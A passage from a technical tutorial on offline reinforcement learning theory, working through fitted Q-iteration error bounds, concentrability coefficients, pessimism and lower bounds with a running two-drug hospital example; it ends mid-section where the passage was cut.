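With a million transitions, fitted Q-iteration can reuse its records and still keep the root-mean-square error between each fitted function f_k and its target Tf_{k−1} within 0.24, on a scale of 10. This error is measured over the data distribution μ, but a hospital wants to know how much return the final policy loses. After K iterations, that policy, π̂, takes the action with the largest value of f_K in each state.

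### The performance difference lemma

Let V*(s) be the largest value of Q* in state s. Suppose a doctor follows π̂ for some number of decisions and then switches to the best policy π*. If the switch comes at once, the return is J(π*), and the later it comes, the closer the return is to J(π̂). Now delay the switch by one decision, from just before decision h to just after it. The patient arrives in the same state s_h either way. The only change is that the doctor takes the action π̂(s_h) there and acts optimally afterwards, which costs V*(s_h) − Q*(s_h, π̂(s_h)) on average, discounted by γ^(h−1). Adding up the costs of all the delays gives the *performance difference lemma*:

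J(π*) − J(π̂) = Σ γ^(h−1) · E[ V*(s_h) − Q*(s_h, π̂(s_h)) ],

where the sum runs over h = 1, 2, … and s_h is the state that π̂ reaches at step h.

In the two-visit problem, where γ = 1, the policy that always prescribes drug A loses 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1 at visit 1. Under this policy, symptoms are severe at visit 2 75% of the time, and when they are severe it loses another 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. By the lemma, the total loss is 0.1 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.25. This matches the difference in returns, since the policy's return is 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.8 + 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.85 and the best policy's is 1.1.

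The learner has f in place of Q*. Because π̂ maximises f, f(s, π̂(s)) is at least f(s, π*(s)), so adding the difference between them can only increase the right-hand side:

V*(s) − Q*(s, π̂(s)) ≤ [ Q*(s, π*(s)) − f(s, π*(s)) ] + [ f(s, π̂(s)) − Q*(s, π̂(s)) ].

The loss in a state is therefore at most the sum of f's errors at two actions, the one the best policy would take and the one π̂ takes. If the root mean square of each error is at most e at every step, the total loss is at most 2e/(1−γ).

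### What concentrability costs

These errors matter in the states that π̂ reaches, but the regression controls them only over μ. Chen and Jiang call a distribution ν over state–action pairs *admissible* if some policy produces it at some step. The policy may use different rules at different steps, which is needed because the bound above involves π̂ up to step h and π* at step h. The concentrability C is the smallest number such that ν(s,a) ≤ C · μ(s,a) for every admissible ν and every pair (s,a).

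Write ‖g‖_ν for the root mean square of a function g under ν. Replacing each ν(s,a) by C · μ(s,a) in the average of g² gives

‖g‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖g‖_μ.

The inequality is tight when all of the regression error falls where there are the fewest records. Suppose drug B makes up a tenth of the first-visit records and all of the error falls on it. Then an error of 0.24 over the records is an error of 0.76 on the patients who get drug B, and a policy that always starts with B has that larger error at the first visit.

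### Unrolling the iterations

It remains to tie f_K to Q*. Since TQ* = Q*, the error after iteration k splits into two parts:

f_k − Q* = (f_k − Tf_{k−1}) + (Tf_{k−1} − TQ*).

The first part is the regression error. If ε bounds it over μ, it is at most √C · ε under any admissible distribution. The second part is γ times the average difference between the largest values of f_{k−1} and Q* at the next state. That difference is at most the gap between the two functions at a single action, the one where the larger of the two maxima occurs. Taking that action is itself something a policy could do, so the distribution one step later is again admissible. Let e_k be the largest value of ‖f_k − Q*‖_ν over admissible ν. Then

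e_k ≤ √C · ε + γ · e_{k−1}.

Unrolling this from k = K down to the arbitrary starting function, whose error is at most Vmax, and inserting the result in 2e/(1−γ) gives Chen and Jiang's theorem:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · [ (1−γ^K)/(1−γ) · √C · ε + γ^K · Vmax ].

For a complete class and reused records, ε² is (56/3) · Vmax² · ln(|F|²/δ)/n. An inherent Bellman error of ε_F adds at most 2√(C · ε_F)/(1−γ)² to the final policy's loss. In the running example, this term is 63 when ε_F = 0.01, and more data does not reduce it.

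The loss scales with the cube of the horizon, 1/(1−γ)³. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from Vmax, the scale of the regression targets. The second comes from the recursion, because errors in each fitted function carry over to the next. The third comes from the performance difference lemma, since π̂ can lose value at every step. To keep the loss below a fixed fraction of Vmax, n has to grow as C · ln(|F|/δ)/(1−γ)⁴, or as C · ln(|F|/δ)/(1−γ)⁶ to keep it below a fixed amount.

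### The worked example

With γ = 0.9, C = 10, a million functions, a million transitions and δ = 0.05, the regression error ε is 0.239 and √C · ε is 0.756. A hundred iterations multiply this by 10, and the start adds 0.0003. The bound is

20 · (7.56 + 0.0003) = 151,

on a loss that cannot exceed 10. It first drops below 10 at about 230 million transitions, and a loss of 1 takes 2.3 × 10¹⁰.

Jiang and Xie's formula for evaluating a fixed policy, with its constant set to 1, gave an error of 1.3 at a million transitions. The bound for the learned policy is about 117 times as large. The extra 1/(1−γ) accounts for a factor of 10, and the explicit constants and the union bound over pairs of functions account for the remaining factor of about 12.

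With γ = 0.99, Vmax is 100 and a hundred iterations are no longer enough. After 100 iterations, the term for the starting function is 200 · 0.366 · 100, or about 7,300, whatever the sample size, and the whole bound is about 103,000. It takes 986 iterations to bring the starting-function term below 1. With enough iterations to make this term negligible, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10, again a tenth of the range, takes 2.3 × 10¹⁴ transitions, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 takes 2.3 × 10¹⁶.

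### A fixed number of stages

In a problem with H stages, at each stage h, π̂ uses the function f_h fitted for that stage. The same proof would work with sums of at most H terms in place of 1/(1−γ). It would bound the loss by H(H+1) · √C · ε, but it counts some errors more than once.

The learner in the earlier example gives drug B a value of 0.7 instead of 0.4 for patients with severe symptoms at visit 2, then fits visit 1 perfectly. It starts with A and loses 0.1. Its function differs from Q* by 0.225 and 0.075 for the two drugs at visit 1, and by 0.3 for patients with severe symptoms at visit 2. The proof adds these errors, counting the visit 2 error twice over 75% of patients, to get 0.75. But the learner made only one mistake, at visit 2, and the errors at visit 1 come from carrying it backwards.

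A better accounting charges only the *Bellman errors* f_h − Tf_{h+1}. The prediction f_1 makes for π̂ exceeds the true return of π̂ by exactly the sum of these errors along the path of π̂. For π*, the prediction falls short of the true return by at most the sum of Tf_{h+1} − f_h along the path of π*. Since π̂ looks at least as good as π* according to f_1, the two statements combine to

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ E_π*[ Tf_{h+1} − f_h ] + Σ E_π̂[ f_h − Tf_{h+1} ].

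In the example, severe symptoms occur 25% of the time on the path of π*, which contributes −0.075 to the bound, and 75% of the time on the path of π̂, which contributes 0.225. The bound is therefore 0.15, while the true loss is 0.1.

Applying √C to each stage and averaging shows that the loss is at most 2H · √(C · E), the result Duan and colleagues state for this setting. Here E is the mean over stages of the squared Bellman error, and C compares each stage's distribution with the records of the same stage. With ten stages, Vmax = 10, C = 10 and a million records per stage, the regression error is 0.25 and the bound is 15.7, compared with 86 from the cruder accounting. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires about 246 million records per stage, or 2.5 billion in all.

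### Getting rid of a horizon factor

The quadratic factor seems necessary in the discounted problem only because of how fitted Q-iteration uses its functions. The last regression makes f_K close to Tf_{K−1}, but π̂ follows f_K at every step, so its loss depends on how close f_K is to Tf_K. Tf_{K−1} and Tf_K can differ a lot because, in the worst case, errors that change between iterations can leave consecutive functions up to 2ε/(1−γ) apart.

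Suppose instead that the doctor follows f_K at the first step, f_{K−1} at the second and so on. Each function is then close to T applied to the function used at the next step, so the argument for stages still applies. The bound falls from 151 to 15 with the same records and regressions. Scherrer and Lesner showed in 2012 that cycling through roughly 1/(1−γ) policies is enough, and that the quadratic dependence is tight for a single fixed policy from approximate value iteration. In their earlier paper, *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Xie and Jiang suspect that practitioners never adopted the idea because it requires storing about 100 policies when γ = 0.99.

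Their own route is to make the Bellman error of a single function small. For any function f with greedy policy π̂, they prove the discounted version of the inequality above, with one factor of 1/(1−γ):

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ( E_π*[Tf − f] + E_π̂[f − Tf] ) / (1−γ).

Here the averages run over all the steps of a policy, with step h weighted by (1−γ)γ^(h−1). The minimax method, which estimates the Bellman error using a second function class, controls the right-hand side directly. Its bound is 2√C/(1−γ) times the Bellman error. A fixed point of fitted Q-iteration also solves the minimax problem, which explains an older observation that value iteration has a linear dependence on 1/(1−γ) when it converges.

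Xie and Jiang's C is smaller as well. In a long chain of states with a single action, it is 1 if the records follow exactly the discounted distribution of the only policy. Chen and Jiang's C is based on the ratio, at each single step, between the probability of being in a state and that state's share of the records. At the first step the process is certain to be in the first state, which makes up only a tenth of the records if γ = 0.9, so the ratio is 10. The ratio grows further along the chain, and with 22 moves Chen and Jiang's C is about 91. Xie and Jiang also replace the largest ratio by its mean square over the records. For a policy that gives drug B to half of the patients when a tenth of the records have it, the largest ratio is 5 and the mean square is 2.8.

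Their other algorithm avoids squares altogether. It chooses the f in F that minimises the largest value, over a class W of weight functions, of

| average over the records of w(s,a) · ( r + γ max f(s′,a′) − f(s,a) ) |.

The next state enters linearly, so its randomness averages out and leaves no variance term to subtract. If w is the ratio of a policy's distribution to μ, the expression estimates that policy's average Bellman error, the quantity that appears in the inequality. This approach requires W, or weighted combinations of its members, to represent this ratio for every candidate policy.

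The table applies the explicit constants in these papers to the running example, with a million functions in every class and all assumptions satisfied exactly. For comparability, C is 10 throughout, although Xie and Jiang's definition would often make it smaller. For γ = 0.99, the table assumes enough iterations that the starting function does not matter.

| Method | Bound from 1 million transitions, γ = 0.9 | Transitions for a loss of 1, γ = 0.9 | Transitions for a loss of 10, γ = 0.99 |
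|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration, last function at every step | 151 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fitted Q-iteration, a different function at each step | 15 | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Minimax method | 60 | 3.6 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Weighted average of Bellman errors | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |

The minimax method's bound has a worse constant than that of fitted Q-iteration but grows more slowly as γ approaches 1. Even the best bound in the table is borderline vacuous with a million transitions.

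### Whole histories instead of states

All of this assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future. Murphy does not assume this. The delay argument for the performance difference lemma still works when values and decisions depend on the patient's entire history, because the switch does not change the history, just as it does not change the state.

What changes is the coverage. Suppose the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/L whatever the history. A particular history and action at stage h can then be up to L^h times as likely under the new policy as in the records, since every earlier action had to match as well. This ratio takes the place of C, and Murphy's bound on the loss is

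Σ 2 · L^(h/2) · (root-mean-square error of f_h against Q*),

with the sum over stages and the errors measured over the records. For two drugs assigned by coin flip, equal errors at every stage get multiplied by 212 over 10 stages and by 229 million over 50. If different histories led to the same few states, a theorist who assumed the Markov property could pool them, and the multiplier would depend on C instead.

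The required sample size is much larger than the multiplier suggests. For a finite class, Murphy's theorem needs a number of trajectories proportional to (16L)^(2(H+1)), so each extra stage multiplies the requirement by 1,024 when L = 2. Importance sampling's requirement also grows exponentially, but it only doubles with each stage. Murphy's factor is about a billion for two stages and 10³³ for ten. The required number of trajectories also grows as the fourth power of the inverse error, which Murphy reduces to the square for linear functions under extra conditions. The 16 comes from repeated use of crude inequalities when errors pass from one stage to the one before. In return, the theorem assumes only that each stage's class contains Q*, not Bellman completeness.

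Murphy's clinical trials had three to five decisions, so a factor exponential in H was less of a concern there than it would be with γ = 0.99. Even so, the theorem is best read as showing that batch Q-learning is consistent without the Markov property, not as a guide to how large a trial should be.

### Why the chain is loose

For the visit 2 mistake, the true loss was 0.1 and the signed Bellman errors gave 0.15. Dropping the signs gives 0.30, because the errors along the two paths no longer offset each other. Suppose, as before, that nine in ten doctors start with A and that the choice at visit 2 is split evenly. The mistaken pair, severe symptoms and drug B, makes up 35% of the visit 2 records, and C is 10 because few doctors prescribe drug B at visit 1. Duan and colleagues' bound is then 1.6, more than the best policy's entire return of 1.1. Most of the increase arises because C inflates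 the visit 2 error to account for a shortage of records at visit 1, where the learner made no error.

A more basic problem is that the proof requires an accurate Q-function, which a good policy doesn't need. If f exceeds Q* by 2 everywhere, it has the same best action as Q* in every state, so its greedy policy loses nothing, but the bound 2e/(1−γ) is 40 for γ = 0.9. Murphy points out that the loss depends on f only through the differences f(s,a) − max f(s,a′), so only these have to be accurate.

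This also hurts the learner when F does not contain Q*. Suppose symptoms have severity 0, 1 or 2 with equal frequency. Drug A always gives a reward of 0.1, and drug B gives 0, 0 and 1 respectively. The learner fits the reward of each drug as a linear function of severity. The least-squares line for B predicts 0.33 at severity 1, so the learner prescribes B there and loses 0.1 on a third of the patients, however large the sample. The line 0.08 × severity would give the best policy, but least squares does not choose it because it fits B's rewards far worse.

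### Faster rates when the best action is clear

Small errors in f change the policy only in states where the best two actions are close in value, and a wrong choice there loses little value. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this to prove a faster rate for regret. Let Δ(s) be the gap in Q* between the best action in state s and the next best action with a different value. Their *margin condition* says that, for every policy the learner might output, the share of visited states with Δ(s) between 0 and x is at most (x/δ₀)^α, for some constants δ₀ and α.

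The argument is short if f is within e of Q* at every state and action. A wrong action then costs at most 2e, and π̂ can only take one in a state whose gap is at most 2e. By the condition, such states make up at most a share (2e/δ₀)^α of its visits. The performance difference lemma gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2e/(1−γ) · (2e/δ₀)^α.

With γ = 0.9, α = 1, δ₀ = 1 and e = 0.05, the usual bound is 1 and this one is 0.1. Reducing e to 0.005 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.001. If e shrinks as 1/√n, this bound shrinks as 1/n.

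Hu and colleagues prove that α is 1 when Q* is linear in features of the state and no policy concentrates its visits too heavily in a small region of feature space. They expect the same in most problems with continuous states. With finitely many states there is a smallest nonzero gap, and the greedy policy is optimal once e is below half of that gap. The expected loss then falls exponentially in n.

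They also ran fitted Q-iteration on a simulated problem with states in the unit square, two actions, six features and γ = 0.9, repeating it 70 times at each of five sample sizes from 64 to 512. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell with a slope of −0.96 (±0.08 at 75% confidence), close to the 1/n rate and far from the standard theorem's 1/√n rate. They tested only one randomly drawn problem, but it is the kind the theory describes.

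The improvement requires f to be accurate at every state and action, whereas the regression bounds control an average. Hu and colleagues prove a pointwise guarantee for linear classes, assuming Bellman completeness and records that cover every direction in feature space. With six-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, the best coverage possible and weight vectors of length 10, their theorem needs more than 3 × 10¹¹ transitions before it bounds the pointwise error by 1. The faster rate also holds only for a fixed problem. When the gaps are tiny compared with the estimation error, the loss still scales as 1/√n, so the result doesn't contradict the worst-case lower bounds. The gap helps only with choosing actions, and an estimate of the learned policy's return still has an error of order 1/√n even when the policy is already optimal.

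## When the batch covers only some policies

The concentrability coefficient C measures how well the batch covers every distribution that any policy can produce. The running example assumes that C is 10, but in some problems no batch could make C that small. In others, the batch covers good policies well and bad ones not at all.

### How small C can be

By definition, C · μ(s,a) is at least the largest probability that any policy has of being at the pair (s,a) at any single step. The shares μ(s,a) add up to 1, so C is at least the sum of these largest probabilities over all pairs. If a given step has a hundred possible pairs, and each is reached with certainty by some policy, C is at least 100 for any batch.

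Chen and Jiang use a tree to show how bad this can get. The tree has depth H = 1/(1−γ), and at each node the learner chooses one of |A| branches. Only the leaves give rewards. Each leaf gives 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, except for one leaf that gives 1 with probability ½ + ε. With two actions and γ = 0.9, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and a policy can reach any of them with certainty, so C is at least 1,024. With γ = 0.99, C is at least 10³⁰.

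Finding the better leaf is like finding the best of 1,024 slot machines, which takes on the order of |A|^H · ln(1/δ)/ε² samples, or about 300,000 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. This many samples are needed even when the function classes are small. F can consist of the Q* of every possible tree, one for each position of the better leaf, so ln|F| is only 6.9. A second class that makes the problem complete has a log size of at most 13.9.

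A better batch would not help either. All the trees have the same known, deterministic transitions, so a learner that is free to explore could collect a sample from any distribution μ and run any batch method on it. The slot-machine bound holds for every way of exploring, so it also covers batch learning. Assuming a small C therefore restricts the environment as well as the data.

Chen and Jiang also describe a family of large problems in which C can be small. Suppose a robot moves between 25 rooms with four actions and sees only a camera image, which is different each time it enters a room. If the image is the state, there are astronomically many states. But under any policy, at any step, the probability of an image s is

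Σ p(z) · P(s|z),

where the sum runs over the rooms z, p(z) is the probability of being in room z, and P(s|z) is the probability of seeing s there. Since p(z) is at most 1, this is at most the sum of P(s|z) over the rooms, which is 25 times the probability of s when someone picks the room uniformly at random. Picking the action uniformly adds a factor of 4. With such data C is at most 100, the number of hidden state–action pairs, however many images there are.

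A policy that visits the rooms uniformly may not exist, so Chen and Jiang build their data only from distributions that policies can produce. They treat each distribution over rooms as a vector and choose up to 25 that span the largest possible volume. Every other distribution a policy can produce is then a combination of the chosen vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. If a coefficient were larger, replacing its chosen vector with the new distribution would increase the volume. An equal mixture of the chosen distributions therefore gives the same bound of 100. The result guarantees that a good batch exists, but the batch a hospital or robot owner already has may be much worse.

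### Coverage measures that depend on the function class

The ratio of probabilities is often stricter than the proofs need. Suppose a patient's ID number is part of the state. New patients have new numbers, so the ratio is infinite, although the ID has no effect on their health. Chen and Jiang point out that their proof for fitted Q-iteration uses C in only one place, the inequality

‖f − Tf′‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖f − Tf′‖_μ for all f and f′ in F.

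C can therefore be defined as the smallest number that makes this true. If no function in F uses the ID, and neither rewards nor transitions depend on it, the ID no longer matters. More generally, suppose the states can be divided into groups so that F treats all states in a group alike, and states in the same group have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each group. If the data are spread evenly over the group–action pairs, C is at most the number of those pairs, even if some states never appear in the data.

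The minimax method needs the inequality only for f′ = f. Chen and Jiang could not extend their analysis of fitted Q-iteration to this weaker condition, and they leave open whether the proof or the algorithm is the limitation.

For linear functions, coverage depends on how the records vary across directions in feature space. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the records, where φ is the feature vector of a state–action pair, and let φ_π be the average feature vector over the steps of π. If the class is complete, the standard measure of coverage for evaluating π is φ_πᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_π, which is small if the records vary enough in the direction of φ_π.

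In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) drop completeness and assume only that Q^π, the Q-function of the policy π being evaluated, is linear in the features φ. They study LSTDQ, a classical method that looks for weights θ that make the Bellman error of φᵀθ uncorrelated with every feature. This means solving Aθ = b, where A = Σ − γ · E[φφ′ᵀ], b is the average of φ times the reward, and φ′ is the feature vector at the next state under π.

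Earlier analyses measured coverage by the inverse of the smallest singular value of A. That number changes if someone measures the features in different units, and it ignores where patients start. Amortila and colleagues replace it with

C_φ = (1−γ)² · φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ A⁻ᵀ φ₀,

where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start. For large n, the error of the estimated return is then at most about Vmax/(1−γ) · √(C_φ · ln(1/δ)/n). The size of the class does not appear, because the learner estimates a single number. A second version holds for every n and uses a C_φ computed from the data, but it replaces ln(1/δ) with d + ln(1/δ) for d features.

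To interpret C_φ, let B be the matrix that best predicts the next feature vector from the current one in the records. Applying B repeatedly gives a sequence of vectors that starts at φ₀. If their discounted average converges, C_φ is the standard linear measure with that average in place of φ_π. If the class is complete, B predicts the average next features exactly, so the two measures are equal. If every state–action pair has its own feature, C_φ is the mean square of the probability ratio over the records.

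Without completeness, the predicted path can be very different from the real one. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and there are no rewards. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and patients start in state 1. The true Q-function is 0, which the class contains. If γ is 0.9 and a third of the records come from state 1, then Σ = 3 and E[φφ′] = 10/3, so A = 3 − 3 = 0. Every weight solves the equation, and C_φ is infinite. The prediction B is 10/9, so the predicted feature grows by a ninth at each step, which exactly cancels the discount. The real feature never exceeds 2, and the ratio of probabilities never exceeds 1.35. If only a tenth of the records came from state 1, C_φ would be 0.47.

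### Why the best estimate can be a bad choice

These measures make it easier to cover a policy, but fitted Q-iteration still requires the data to cover all policies. An example with one visit and two drugs shows why. Suppose 9,990 recorded patients took drug A, which cures 65% of patients, and 10 took drug B, which cures 50%. The estimate for A will be very close to 0.65. There is a 17% chance that at least seven of the ten patients on B recover, in which case a learner that picks the drug with the highest estimate chooses B. If there were twenty rarely used drugs like B, the chance that at least one looked better than A would be about 98%.

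A uniform bound alone does not prevent this. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the two drugs, with δ = 0.05, give a margin of 0.015 for A and 0.47 for B. Both estimates are within their margins even when B seems to cure 70%. The earlier proof for choosing the best estimate also counts the learned policy's margin, which here can be as large as 0.47.

*Pessimism* means ranking the drugs by their lower bounds instead. For A the lower bound is about 0.635, while for B it is 0.23 after seven cures out of ten and only 0.53 after ten out of ten, so the learner chooses A. Write Ĵ(a) for the estimate of drug a and m(a) for its margin. If all the margins hold and â is the drug with the highest lower bound, then for any drug a

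J(â) ≥ Ĵ(â) − m(â) ≥ Ĵ(a) − m(a) ≥ J(a) − 2m(a).

The bound no longer includes the margin of the chosen drug. The learner loses at most 0.03 compared with A, for which there is plenty of data, and at most 0.94 compared with B, for which there is almost none. The second guarantee is nearly worthless, as it should be, because if B actually cured 90% of patients, the pessimistic learner would still choose A and lose 0.25.

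### Pessimism over consistent functions

When there are several visits, a policy has no single margin, because the records contain transitions rather than returns. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) derives one from the Bellman equation. For a policy π, let T^π be the Bellman operator with the maximum replaced by the value of π's own action at the next state, and let Q^π be its fixed point. The learner fixes a class Π of policies and proceeds as follows.

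1. For each π in Π and each f in F, estimate the Bellman error of f under T^π as the minimax method does, with targets r + γf(s′, π(s′)) and F itself as the second class.
2. Let F_π be the set of functions whose estimated error is below a threshold. These are the functions consistent with the data.
3. Choose the policy π̂ for which the smallest value of f(s₀, π(s₀)) over F_π is largest, where s₀ is the starting state.

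The threshold is 139 · Vmax² · ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n, assuming that F contains Q^π for every π in Π and is complete under every T^π. With probability at least 1−δ, for all policies π in Π at once, F_π contains Q^π and every f in F_π has a small true Bellman error over μ. The first holds because a function can fit the targets of Q^π better than Q^π itself only by chance. The second holds because if f had a large error, T^πf, which is in F, would have fitted the targets clearly better.

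Let π be any policy in Π that the learner wants to match, and let f_π be the function in F_π with the smallest value at the start.

- J(π̂) is the starting value of the Q-function of π̂, which is among its consistent functions. So J(π̂) is at least the smallest starting value for π̂.
- The learner chose π̂ because its smallest starting value was the largest. So J(π̂) ≥ f_π(s₀, π(s₀)).
- Adding up the Bellman errors of f_π along the path of π gives J(π) − f_π(s₀, π(s₀)) = E_π[T^πf_π − f_π]/(1−γ), where E_π averages over the steps of π with the usual discounted weights.
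- Let C_π be the largest ratio, over f in F, between the mean squared Bellman error of f under T^π on the steps of π and the same error on the records. Then the average above is at most √C_π times the root-mean-square Bellman error of f_π over μ.

Up to a constant factor, this gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ Vmax/(1−γ) · √( C_π · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

The bound does not depend on which states π̂ visits. Suppose the hospital could also prescribe a third drug that no past doctor has used. Then C is infinite, and so are all the bounds for fitted Q-iteration. But for the policy that starts with drug B and then treats by symptoms, the ratio is still at most 10, so a learner can find a policy nearly as good. If the records come from a policy in Π, C_π is 1 for that policy, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than the doctors' policy.

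With a million each of functions, policies and transitions, C_π = 10 and the constant set to 1, the bound is about 1.8. The corresponding formula for evaluating a single policy gave 1.3, so searching over the policies raises the bound only a little. But the explicit threshold is 0.43 in this case, and if functions with true errors of that size remain in F_π, the bound is about 21, again more than the largest possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would then take about 430 million transitions.

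The guarantee also applies to a policy that the records cover only in part. In their proof, Xie and colleagues split the states and actions that π visits into a covered part and a remainder. The covered part contributes the usual error, and the remainder contributes error in proportion to its probability and to how much the consistent functions differ there. In an example they draw, moving more of the policy's visits into the remainder reduces the largest ratio from about 25.8 to 3.7. The user doesn't have to choose the split, because it appears only in the proof and the bound holds for the best one. Some earlier methods required the user to choose a cutoff in advance and ignored pairs whose estimated density in the records fell below it.

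### What bonuses cost and what the consistent set costs

The more common form of pessimism subtracts a bonus at every state and action, like the allowance for linear functions that enlarged the class of regression targets. It is simple to compute because it takes one regression per stage. But f minus the bonus is usually not in F, so completeness of F does not guarantee that T maps it into F. The usual analysis of bonuses avoids this problem by assuming that T maps every function to a linear one, a much stronger condition.

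Xie and colleagues keep every target in F, so ordinary completeness is enough. They are pessimistic only about the value at the start, not at every later state. For linear functions with d features, their error bound grows as √(d/n) when there are few actions, while the best earlier bound, which used bonuses, grew as d/√n. With 100 features, their method therefore needs about a hundredth as many records for the same error bound, ignoring logarithms.

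Fitted Q-iteration has a single operator T, so a union bound over pairs of functions is enough. Here each policy has its own operator and its own consistent set, and all of these sets must be valid at once because the learner compares the policies on the same data. The union bound must therefore also cover the policies, which adds ln|Π| to the logarithm. F must also contain the Q-functions of all the policies in Π, including the bad ones.

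The method as stated also requires too much computation when there are a million policies and F is large, because it has to solve a constrained minimization for every policy in Π. Xie and colleagues therefore also analyze an iterative version that starts from a policy choosing actions uniformly at random. Each round finds the function that minimizes the starting value plus a multiple of the estimated Bellman error, then shifts the policy's probabilities toward the actions to which this function assigns the highest values. The final policy picks one round at random and follows that round's policy throughout. For linear functions, the minimization in each round is a quadratic problem.

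This version has a weaker guarantee. The policy after t rounds depends on t functions, so the logarithm of the number of possible policies grows in proportion to t, but too few rounds leave the policy far from optimal. With n transitions, the best compromise is about n^(2/5) rounds, or 250 for a million transitions, and the error then shrinks only as n^(−1/5). Halving the error takes 32 times as many transitions instead of four times. For linear functions the rate improves to n^(−1/3), because all the policies belong to one family with a fixed number of weights.

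### Four functions and a trillion states

Fitted Q-iteration requires of F only that it contain Q*, but it needs the records to cover every policy. Bellman-consistent pessimism needs them to cover only a single policy, but it requires F to contain many Q-functions. It would be convenient to need only Q* in F and coverage of a single policy.

| F contains | F is complete | The records cover | Is this enough to learn efficiently? |
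|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | under T | every policy | yes |
| Q^π for every policy in Π | under every T^π | the comparison policy | yes |
| Q*, and all functions are linear | under T | the best policy | yes |
| Q*, with no restriction on the functions | under T | the best policy | no |

The answer in the last row comes from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026). Its counterexample has a starting state with two actions, u and v. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and leads to a random state in a red group. The other gives a reward of 1 with the slightly higher probability ½ + Δ and leads to a random state in a blue group. Each group contains m states, and each of these states has only one action, which gives no reward and leads to a red or a blue end state, depending on the group. In the end state,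 the learner chooses among three actions with fixed rewards.

| End state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In half of the problems in the family, x and y trade places. The problems also differ in which of u and v leads to the blue group and in how the middle states are assigned to the groups. In the records, past decision makers chose u and v equally often and always chose z at the end.

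The best policy takes the action that leads to blue and then z, for a return of 1.5 + Δ. The records cover it with a ratio of only 2. A policy that goes to red and then takes the right action there has a return of 1.5. But x and y never appear in the records, so the learner cannot know which of them gives 1 and which gives −2. Guessing gives −½ on average, so its best choice in the red end state is z, which gives 0. For this learner, the red route therefore returns only ½, which is 1 + Δ less than the blue route.

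F needs only four functions. Playing well earns 1 from either end state, so Q* is 1 in every middle state, red or blue. At the start, Q* is 1.5 for one action and 1.5 + Δ for the other, so there are two possible versions of the start values, depending on which action is better. There are also two possible versions of the end values. Combining these gives four functions, and this class is complete. It contains no information about which middle states are red.

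That leaves two ways to find out which action leads to blue. The learner can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. Or it can look for a middle state that appears in two records, once as the next state after u or v and once as the state before an end state. With n records of each kind and 2m middle states, the expected number of such matches is n²/(2m), so the learner needs n to be around √m. This is the birthday problem. Liu and colleagues prove that if m is at least 4n², the average loss of any algorithm is at least

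½ · (1 + Δ) · (1 − 6n²/m − 4√n · Δ).

With a trillion middle states, Δ = 0.00001 and 100,000 records of each kind, this is 0.43. If the ratio of 2 held for every policy, a bound of the usual form with its constant set to 1 would be below 0.1.

In an ordinary problem, a learner that cannot tell apart two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ by choosing the wrong one. Here it loses about 1, because the red route's value of 1.5 assumes a final action that the learner cannot identify. Bellman-consistent pessimism would need F to contain the Q-function of the policy that always ends with z. That function is 0 in red middle states and 1 in blue ones. Since the groups are unknown, F would need one such function for each possible assignment of states to groups. The logarithm of the number of these functions is about 1.4m, so the bound would still grow with the number of states.

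To cover smaller losses, Liu and colleagues add an initial step that leads into the construction with probability 4ε. Achieving an average loss of ε then takes on the order of (1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²) records, where S is the number of states. Whole trajectories would reveal the answer in the original construction, because a single one shows both the first action and the end state. They therefore add more layers of middle states. At each layer, the recording policy either stays in the same group or jumps to a random state of either group, with equal probability. A trajectory is informative only if it never jumps. The required sample size is then of order min(2^H, √S, 1/Δ²)/ε, divided by a power of H.

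### Estimating values and deciding what to do

In this example the learner knows Q* almost perfectly. All four functions have a Bellman error of at most Δ along the path of the best policy. What it lacks is a safe decision. Liu and colleagues separate the two problems. From the data, the learner builds a set of candidates for Q*, and from that a set of possible models, namely all those whose Q* is among the candidates. It then chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture, that makes the following quantity as small as possible for the worst model M in the set:

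(loss of the policy in M) − λ · (largest squared Bellman error of any candidate in M).

The error in the second term is the average along the path of M's own best policy, and λ is a constant that the user sets. Call the smallest achievable worst case the *decision complexity*. If Q* is among the candidates, the true model is one of those the learner guarded against, so its loss is at most

decision complexity + λ · (largest squared Bellman error of any candidate in the true model).

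The second term of this sum is the estimation error, which depends only on how well the records cover the best policy. In the four-function example, the estimation error is λ · Δ², while the decision complexity is about ½.

This rule is more careful than the pessimism that methods based on Q* generally use, which picks the candidate with the lowest starting value and acts greedily on it. Suppose there is one state and two candidates. The first gives action x a value of 1 and y a value of 0, and the second gives x 0.49 and y 0.51. The second has the lower best value, so the usual method chooses y, and loses 1 if the first is right. Choosing x loses at most 0.02. Now suppose the second candidate instead values x at 0 and y at 1, and there is a third action worth 0.99 under both candidates. The new rule chooses the third action, which is never the best but loses only 0.01.

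Liu and colleagues identify three conditions under which the decision complexity is small.

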